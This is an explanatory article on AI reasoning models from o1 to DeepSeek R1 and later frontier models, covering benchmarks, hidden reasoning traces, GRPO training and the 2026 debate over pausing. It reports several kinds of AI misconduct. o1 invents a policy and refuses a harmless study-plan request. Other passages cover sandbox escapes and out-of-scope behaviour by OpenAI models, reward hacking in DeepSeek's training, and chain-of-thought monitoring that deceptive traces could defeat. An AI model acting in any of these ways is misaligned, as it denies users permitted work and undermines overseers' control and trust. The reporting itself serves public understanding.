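# Competition over AI reasoning models since 2024, and what undisclosed internals mean for outside scrutiny

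## What is a reasoning model, and what did OpenAI show and hide in 2024?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced the idea to a wide public on 12 September 2024 with a model called o1-preview. The company published test scores far above those of its previous flagship, GPT-4o. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning and disclosed almost nothing about how it had trained the model.

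### How such a model works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the previous layer. Each layer's weights determine how it does this. Weights are numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them.

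Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model, study it and alter it, so whether a developer releases them matters throughout the competition over these systems. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Closed models, including GPT-4o and o1, are available only through the developer's product or its API, the programming interface through which other companies' software sends requests.

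Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and the training program adjusts the weights to correct its errors. This makes the model good at imitating text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. If a machine can check the answer, as with a sum that has a known result or code that must pass tests, the model can practise on a vast scale without human marking. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord points out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this kind of learning can take a system beyond the human examples it started from, but he estimates that it yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as next-token prediction.

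Since a paper of May 2022, users had been adding "think step by step" to their prompts to get models to write out their steps. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as an extension of this trick. OpenAI's change was to use reinforcement learning to make the model good at reasoning this way. Each token of reasoning takes another pass through the model's layers, so a model that reasons at length uses more computation on the question. This computation is called test-time compute, as opposed to the computation used in training.

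### What happens when a user asks o1 a question

Suppose someone selects o1-preview in ChatGPT and enters a competition maths problem. The model first generates reasoning tokens, in which it tries an approach, checks it, and perhaps drops it and tries another. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and writing it can take from a few seconds to several minutes. The user does not see the trace, only a short, tidier account of it written by a summarising model, followed by the answer.

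The raw text can be much odder than a summary suggests. OpenAI (2024) printed parts of one trace in the system card for the full o1, the document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The user had asked for a study plan, apparently for an application to a Chinese university. The model wrote that institutions warn applicants against cheating with AI, and concluded, "I should not produce final text. It's doping." No such rule existed, and OpenAI classed the case as a hallucinated policy. The user received a one-line refusal without a reason.

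ChatGPT subscribers paid nothing extra for the unseen reasoning, though OpenAI (2024) at first limited them to 30 o1-preview messages a week. Developers using the API did pay for it, because OpenAI counts reasoning tokens as output. A thread on the company's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 tokens. At the $60 per million output tokens listed on OpenAI's *o1 Preview* model page, that costs roughly 20 cents, including 18 cents for text the customer never sees. GPT-4o cost $15 per million output tokens at the time, so a 300-token answer cost under half a cent.

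If the reasoning uses up the token limit a developer has set, the model stops before writing any answer, and the developer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI's current developer guide, which recommends a much later model, gpt-6.2-astra, for most reasoning work, still includes this warning. The raw reasoning tokens are also still hidden, though developers can now request a summary.

### The results of September 2024

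OpenAI's research post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported the scores and based most of its argument on three tests. AIME is a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Codeforces is a programming contest site that ranks competitors by Elo rating, the system used in chess. GPQA Diamond is a set of expert-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

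| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating (percentile of human competitors) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt per question | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

The right-hand column shows scores for a model that nobody outside OpenAI could buy in September. OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller, cheaper version, o1-mini, but headlined the scores of a successor still in development. On AIME, the successor scored 30 percentage points higher than o1-preview.

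The number of attempts matters as well. In its product announcement OpenAI gave the contest result as 83% against GPT-4o's 13%, figures that match the majority votes over 64 attempts. The claim that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the country depends on a still more generous procedure, in which the model produced 1,000 answers to each problem and a "learned scoring function" ranked them. That brought the average to 13.9 questions out of 15; with one attempt each it was 11.1. (GPT-4o's own single-attempt score is 9.3% in the post's table and 12% in its text, a discrepancy that makes no difference to the comparison.)

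OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer the GPQA Diamond questions and found that o1 was the first model to outscore them. The company added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. The single-attempt score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. Human raters who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o on open-ended requests preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some language tasks.

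OpenAI measured these scores itself in 2024, and later models have surpassed them. The forum post *Scaling inference* gives a Codeforces rating of 2,727 for o3, the successor that OpenAI announced months later. The scores still matter because they showed other developers that the approach worked.

### Two curves and a logarithmic axis

The same post included two charts that drew at least as much attention as the scores. Both show o1's accuracy on AIME, with one attempt per problem, rising with the amount of computation used, for reinforcement learning in one chart and for answering in the other. The points in each chart lie close to a straight line.

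The horizontal axes are logarithmic, however, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor. Ord reads the test-time chart as a rise in accuracy from about 20% to 80% for a hundredfold increase in computation, or 30 points for every factor of ten. If reaching 20% takes one unit of computation, reaching 50% takes ten and reaching 80% takes a hundred. The training curve is about half as steep, since a hundredfold increase raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. On Ord's reading, a developer would need around 10,000 times the reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times the test-time compute. Neither line can continue indefinitely, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and Ord takes both to be the middle of an S-shaped curve.

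How impressive is that? Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that the format flatters the result. Costs that grow exponentially are typical of brute force, and when a separate research team simply ran ordinary models over and over and kept the best answer, its results traced much the same shape. The essay's guess is that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI's chart cannot settle the matter, partly because the company left the numbers off the horizontal axes. (Ord notes that a later version of the chart includes relative values, though not absolute ones.)

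OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra training in programming on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. It generated many candidate programs and used a selection procedure to choose which 50 to submit; a random choice would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

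A developer pays for training once but pays for test-time compute on every question. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added roughly 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, while most of the headline gains may need about 30 times as much computation per answer. If he is right, a rival that already had a strong pretrained model needed to spend only a little more on training, but it lacked the training method.

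### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI disclosed almost none of that recipe. In its launch-day system card, OpenAI (2024) says little about the algorithm beyond the phrase "large-scale reinforcement learning". Jerry Tworek, a research lead at the company, told The Verge that o1 used "a completely new optimization algorithm and a new training dataset" (quoted in Futurism's *A Copy Editor's Worst Nightmare*), but in that remark he did not say what was new about either.

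The description of the data is just as general. OpenAI's December system card lists public web pages and scientific literature, paywalled material from commercial partners, and datasets built in-house, all of which a competitor could have guessed. It omits the problems the model practised on, how many there were, and where they came from.

The reward design is the most important missing detail for anyone trying to reproduce o1. OpenAI did not say whether a reasoning trace scored highly for reaching a correct final answer, for sound intermediate steps, for another model's approval, or for some mixture of these. Rewarding checkable answers became the standard explanation of how reasoning models learn, but that explanation did not come from the o1 launch. OpenAI also did not disclose the model's size or architecture, as DeepLearning.AI noted in its report *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*.

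### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning

OpenAI gave reasons for hiding the reasoning traces, but not for withholding details of the training method. In its research post, it cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

Of its reasons for hiding the reasoning trace, OpenAI gave an argument only for monitoring. It wrote that a trace might let the company "read the mind" of a model, for instance to catch it manipulating a user. That works only if the trace reflects what the model is really doing. If the developer rewarded traces for looking polite and compliant, the model might learn to write such traces without changing its behaviour, and the trace would be useless as a warning. OpenAI therefore said it could not train "policy compliance or user preferences" into the reasoning. But a trace that hasn't been trained to be acceptable may contain things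 the company would not want customers to see, so OpenAI hides it.

The argument is serious, but it supports leaving the traces untrained more strongly than it supports hiding them, since OpenAI can monitor a trace whether or not the user sees it. The case for hiding them also depends on the company's reluctance to display unaligned text, and perhaps on a worry that publishing traces would create pressure to clean them up. The argument is also in some tension with an earlier part of the post, where OpenAI reports that it taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. OpenAI credits this training for a rise from 0.22 to 0.84 on a test of how well the model resists users who try to talk it out of its rules. A developer can teach a model rules without grading its traces for obedience, but the post does not say where OpenAI drew the line between the two.

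The case depends on traces being faithful and legible, as the post says, and in December OpenAI called their accuracy an open research question. By then it had tried the idea by having GPT-4o check about 100,000 of o1-preview's traces and answers, all responses to synthetic prompts, for deception. The monitor flagged 0.17% of them, and about half of those involved invented policies like the one behind the refused study plan.

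OpenAI mentioned competitive advantage but did not elaborate. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers training models on reasoning it had paid to produce. This practice is called distillation, and a full reasoning trace provides much more to train on than the answer alone.

Willison, who builds software on top of language models, objected to the policy on the day of the launch. He wrote that interpretability and transparency are everything for that work, and that running a complex prompt with key details of its evaluation hidden from him felt like "a big step backwards". OpenAI had conceded that the decision had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them in part by training the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This helps a reader who wants the ideas much more than a developer who needs to find out why an answer went wrong.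 Willison also expected other laboratories, including those that publish their weights, to start replicating the results.

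## How did rival developers respond?

Willison's forecast came true after 69 days, when the Chinese company DeepSeek opened a preview of a reasoning model called R1-Lite on 20 November 2024. Users could read its whole reasoning trace. Alibaba followed eight days later, and Google three weeks after that. By late February 2025 Moonshot AI, xAI and Anthropic had reasoning models too.

The table lists the launches, including OpenAI's. "Shown" means users could read the trace instead of a summary, and "paper" means the developer published a technical account of the training.

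| Launch | Days after o1-preview | Model | Trace | Weights | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Nov 2024 | 69 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | Shown | Closed | No |
| 28 Nov 2024 | 77 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | Shown | Open | No |
| 19 Dec 2024 | 98 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Shown | Closed | No |
| 20 Dec 2024 | 99 | OpenAI o3 (announcement only) | – | – | No |
| 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 | Shown | Open | Paper |
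| 20 Jan 2025 | 130 | Moonshot AI Kimi k1.5 | Shown | Closed | Paper |
| 31 Jan 2025 | 141 | OpenAI o3-mini | Summary | Closed | No |
| 17 Feb 2025 | 158 | xAI Grok 3 | Partly shown | Closed | No |
| 24 Feb 2025 | 165 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Shown | Closed | No |
| 25 Mar 2025 | 194 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shown at first | Closed | No |
| 16 Apr 2025 | 216 | OpenAI o3 (release) | Summary | Closed | No |

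All eight rival models showed users at least part of the reasoning trace, which OpenAI had refused to do. Otherwise, most were about as closed as o1. Alibaba published weights but no paper, and Moonshot published a paper but no weights. Only DeepSeek published both, in January 2025, and its paper described a reinforcement-learning method of the kind OpenAI had kept secret. Some developers also restricted what users could see of the traces. xAI obscured parts of Grok 3's reasoning from the start to make copying harder, and Google replaced Gemini's traces with summaries in May 2025.

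In *Google's new "thinking" model isn't quite as good as o1*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) gave Google's Flash Thinking some of the puzzles he had used on o1 in September. It correctly answered that 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters, and that 20 pairs of dice cannot add up to 250 (the maximum is 240). He judged it "not quite on the level of o1, but it's pretty close". He was at least as interested in the price. Google had not yet set one for the new model, but Flash is its small, cheap line. The previous version of Flash cost 30 cents per million output tokens, while OpenAI's cheapest reasoning model, o1-mini, cost 40 times as much.

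OpenAI announced o3 the day after Google's release and put it on sale 117 days later. In between, it released o3-mini, eleven days after DeepSeek-R1, and offered it even to free ChatGPT users. The o3-mini release may have been a reply to DeepSeek, but the o3 announcement closed a twelve-day run of product news that OpenAI had scheduled beforehand.

Rivals took ten weeks to produce something like o1, but more than six months to overtake it. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index o1, which Epoch dates to 17 December 2024, scored 142.7. The first rival to pass it was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6 and which Epoch dates to 31 March 2025, a few days after Google launched it. Sixteen days later, o3 retook the lead with 147.1. These margins are small relative to the uncertainty, since Gemini's 90% confidence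 interval overlaps with those of both o1 and o3. The scores are good evidence that Google had caught up by the spring of 2025, but weaker evidence that it was ever ahead.

### Why the gap closed so quickly

OpenAI kept its method hidden but showed that it worked, which removed much of the risk from trying something similar. Google had a particular reason to pay attention because it had reportedly struggled to improve Gemini 2.0 much by adding more training data, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 "Flash Thinking" is Google's answer to OpenAI's o1*. How much OpenAI's example sped up its rivals is conjecture, and DeepSeek's timing suggests it was not the only cause. Ten weeks is very short for such a project to go from nothing to a public preview, so DeepSeek had probably started on reasoning before September.

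Some of the techniques behind reasoning models were already public. Step-by-step prompting dated from 2022, and researchers outside OpenAI were publishing work on test-time compute. The Decoder describes a Hugging Face experiment in which a Llama model with one billion parameters (weights), given more computation for each answer, performed as well as one eight times its size. Experiments like this showed how to get more out of a finished model, but not how to train one to reason well.

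The role of staff movement is harder to assess. The documented case is Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google brought him back through a deal with his company, Character.AI, worth up to $2.5 billion, and put him to work on reasoning models. The Decoder wrote that Flash Thinking "appears to be the first result" of his work, but this was a guess. Because Shazeer came from Character.AI and not OpenAI, his return is evidence of how much Google was willing to spend, not of a leak. It is plausible that people leaving OpenAI took its methods to competitors, since researchers in the industry change employers often, but for these first models that remains speculation.

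Low cost is probably the strongest of the explanations, if Ord is right that reinforcement learning added so little to the training bill. His figure is an outsider's estimate, since OpenAI has never published its own. Google's release fits this explanation. The company announced the Gemini 2.0 family on 11 December and released a reasoning version of its Flash model eight days later. Lee noted that the name "Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking" openly marks the model as a modification of ordinary Flash, whereas OpenAI chose a name that suggested a new kind of system, though many observers believed o1 was a variant of something like GPT-4o. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of using an even cheaper method, training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

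### A lead of about seven weeks

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times up to June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In that period, o1 led the longest, at just over three months. Because the median is calculated per model, some of the turnover may come from companies replacing their own leading models.

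Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. In an April 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which they attributed to reasoning models.

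By the autumn of 2026, three companies had models with nearly equal scores. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 points each and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166. At 14 points a year, that gap is about eleven weeks of progress. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had scored a record 174, more than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. On a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place from Opus 5.5 in late October, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). Fable 5.2 passed it within weeks with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

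First place on an index may not mean much to someone choosing a model. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee put Astra first overall, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on programming tests alone. Epoch's values change between editions (Astra had 166 there and 169 in October), so comparing across editions can mislead by a few points. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models in November on tasks from Epoch's own office. The six included the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

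Open-weight models have stayed close behind. Epoch estimated their average lag across all subjects at about three months, and later at about four. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity-only version of the index, while Opus 5.5 and Astra scored 171. Mantell and Stewart place GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier, and warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests. The cybersecurity lag and the overall average measure different things, so the larger figure doesn't show that the overall lag has doubled.

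Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

### Is it a race?

Through 2025, there was little dispute that developers were in a race in the usual sense, as OpenAI apparently changed its plans because of a competitor's release. When Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's flagship on important tests that November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red", told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and postponed other products. Wrede (2025), in *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top*, also cites a report that OpenAI intended its next reasoning model as an answer to Google's.

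The word fits the events of 2026 less well. In July an unreleased OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing its hacking ability, and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Researchers took about a week to notice, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety. Altman said that training on Astra had stopped for more than two weeks and that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. He said getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Three days later Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning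 environments for several weeks.

OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra itself and added safety tests after concluding that the model might reach "critical", the level at which a system can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected targets without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, and confirmed the "critical" rating, its first for any model, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

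Nine days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title is similar to that of a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked developers to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He argued that one company acting alone would not be enough, and he also wanted common standards among democratic governments and negotiations with countries such as China. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

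OpenAI soon had to stop again, halting training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported that on 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI shelved the next version of its flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said the next day, in an interview quoted in Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle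 AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

### The case against a joint slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that a developer that needs to slow down for safety should do so without waiting for others. He wrote that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to train at a safe pace, because companies face liability for harm and customers will not want agents that ignore instructions. Meta had held back its Muse model for several months on safety and security grounds, and he said, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He supported independent evaluators and expected trust and alignment to become what distinguishes models from one another (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). He also urged companies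 to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of for AI that improves itself.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, describes Zuckerberg's view as close to that of Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made Zuckerberg's point more harshly. He told the laboratories to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hinder newer rivals.

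Donald Trump's objection was about China. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called the executives' warnings a hoax. On 29 September he promised never to stifle the technology. The same day, he and a group of company leaders signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews (Associated Press, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

OpenAI's behaviour gives Zuckerberg and Sacks some support, since the company paused training without waiting for anyone else. But its two pauses followed security failures and lasted weeks at most, so they are little evidence of whether a company would hold back for months because of a worry alone. While GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public and followed it with Carbon. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 within two months of its chief executive's essay and shortly before its planned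 stock-market debut, adding to the competitive pressure that Amodei had described.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it had shelved the previous version. The median model stays on top of Epoch's index for about that long, so at the current pace a company can lose the lead through a delay of this length. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic had just set the same prices for Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The technology site InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model OpenAI rates "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning its ability to speed up the development of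 new AI.

Trump's argument could hold only for a pause longer than any that has happened. The shortest American lead over China that Epoch AI has measured is four months, which is much longer than a pause of 11 or even 50 days. A coordinated slowdown of a year might exceed the American lead, but past gaps cannot show whether Chinese developers would use the time to catch up.

It is still fair to call the competition over releases and prices a race. The word fits training less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work for weeks even though their rivals could use that time. Public scores showed no slowdown by mid-November, when the record score was above the trend, but much of the ability of the models released that month may come from training done before the pauses.

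Any agreement on pace would also need a measure of progress. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in late November on how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, and proposed that other developers do the same so that the industry could use the measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It depends on the text as well as the model, so the companies' figures would be comparable only if they all tested on the same material. Each company would also have to reveal a measure of its progress that competitors could use too.

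## What did DeepSeek's published method reveal?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that explained how it had trained them. R1-Zero, the experiment behind the R1 product, is the more informative model because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper with much more about data, costs and failed attempts.

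Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens but not trained further. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

### How R1-Zero learned from its own answers

Training repeated one cycle thousands of times. Each cycle began with problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in maths, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between two tags and then give an answer. It gave no advice on how to reason, so that it could see what the model would develop on its own.

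The model first wrote several separate answers to the same problem. When DeepSeek later repeated the experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, that model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems at every step.

A program then scored each answer. A maths answer earned 1 if the final result matched the known one and 0 otherwise, and code had to pass a set of tests. A second rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the tags. The program did not score the quality of the reasoning. Rewards work less well for subjective matters, such as people's preferences about chatbot text, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. DeepSeek even excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

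Next, the training program compared each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r is the list of rewards for the whole group, and std is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. The result, Aᵢ, is the advantage of answer i. Training should make an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

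If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software has to avoid dividing by it.) The model learns nothing about the problem from such a group, however many tokens it generated. The training signal is strongest when about half the answers are correct, so the choice of problems matters.

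Finally, the training program adjusted the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over many problems:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ]

- G is the number of answers in the group, and Σᵢ adds up the terms for all of them.
- ρᵢ is the probability that the model now assigns to answer i, divided by the probability it assigned when it wrote the answer. It starts at 1 and moves as the weights change.
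- The clip function holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number that the developer chooses.
- Dᵢ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, an earlier copy of itself. It equals x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the answer divided by the current model's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.
- β sets how heavily drift counts.

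If ε is 0.2, for example, then once a correct answer has become 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, making it even more likely adds nothing to J. Likewise, once a wrong answer has become 20% less likely, making it even less likely adds nothing. This keeps any one batch from moving the model very far. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the drift penalty was light (β = 0.001) and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over time.

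DeepSeek calls this algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and its researchers had already described it in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The usual alternative, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This takes a lot of computing power, and the prediction is difficult when later steps in a long trace may contradict earlier ones. DeepSeek compared the two methods on maths problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at its common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO is therefore attractive mainly because it needs less computing power and is easier to run.

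### What changed during training

According to the January paper, R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt at the start of training and 71.0% by the end. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. OpenAI's corresponding figures for o1 were 74.4% and 83.3%.

The peer-reviewed version gives a higher single-attempt AIME score of 77.9%, as does Nature Asia's press release. R1-Zero's score on GPQA Diamond also rose between the versions, from 73.3% to 75.8%, while its results on three other tests stayed the same. Either AIME figure supports the main finding, but anyone comparing R1-Zero with another model needs to check which one they are using.

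The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though DeepSeek had not asked for long answers. It concluded that the model had learned to use more computation on hard problems. DeepSeek also found that words suggesting second thoughts, such as "mistake", "however" and "check", appeared five to seven times as often as at the beginning. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one trace, the model broke off its algebra to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

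That line became famous, but it is weaker evidence than the test scores because a model can write "wait" without correcting anything. DeepSeek's interpretation is plausible because the model's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose, but their length does not show how much of the improvement came from self-correction.

R1-Zero's reasoning traces were also unpleasant to read because they mixed languages. DeepSeek attributed this to pretraining on mostly Chinese and English text. No reward depended on how the reasoning read, so training did not discourage the mixing. In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the mixing got steadily worse during training unless DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency. With that reward, maths performance held up and coding performance fell slightly.

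OpenAI had argued for leaving reasoning traces untrained so that it could monitor them. R1-Zero shows a practical difficulty with this approach, since a trace can become harder to follow even when nobody has trained the model to conceal anything.

### The extra stages that produced R1

To make a model people could use, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it in four stages. The table shows the scores after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a baseline model.

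| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| 1. Imitating readable traces | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| 3. Imitating 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request (R1) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

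For the first stage, DeepSeek collected thousands of readable R1-Zero traces that reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, another DeepSeek model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The second stage again used rule-based rewards, plus the reward for language consistency.

DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only those with correct answers, and added about 200,000 on subjects such as writing and factual questions. It trained a fresh copy of the base model on both sets, so R1 learned partly by imitating correct solutions from an earlier version. In the last stage, DeepSeek used rules to score answers to reasoning problems and trained reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness.

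These stages barely raised the AIME score and lowered the GPQA score. They mostly improved readability, programming and ordinary usefulness. They also gave R1 the voice that users found engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 writes "I" because DeepSeek chose examples that did. DeepSeek warned that the vivid style mostly reflects its own engineering and could lead users to trust the model too much.

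Training with learned reward models led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek limited this kind of training to a few hundred steps, and it considers tasks whose answers can't be reliably checked an unsolved problem for the method.

R1's training data may have included test questions. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from the pretraining data because they overlapped with test material, but it admits that its filter cannot catch paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better check because it did not exist when DeepSeek trained R1. The model solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, against 12.0 for o1, so memorised questions cannot explain most of its ability.

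### What the $294,000 covers

The September version estimated the cost of training at $294,000, a figure that newspapers often quoted as the price of building R1. The estimate multiplies 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It includes $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1, and $10,000 for generating the examples used for imitation.

The $294,000 figure for R1 leaves out the base model, which cost roughly $6 million according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek R1 is now a peer-reviewed AI model*. It also leaves out salaries, the annotators' pay and DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on smaller models and different chips, so a company starting from nothing could not have made R1 for that amount.

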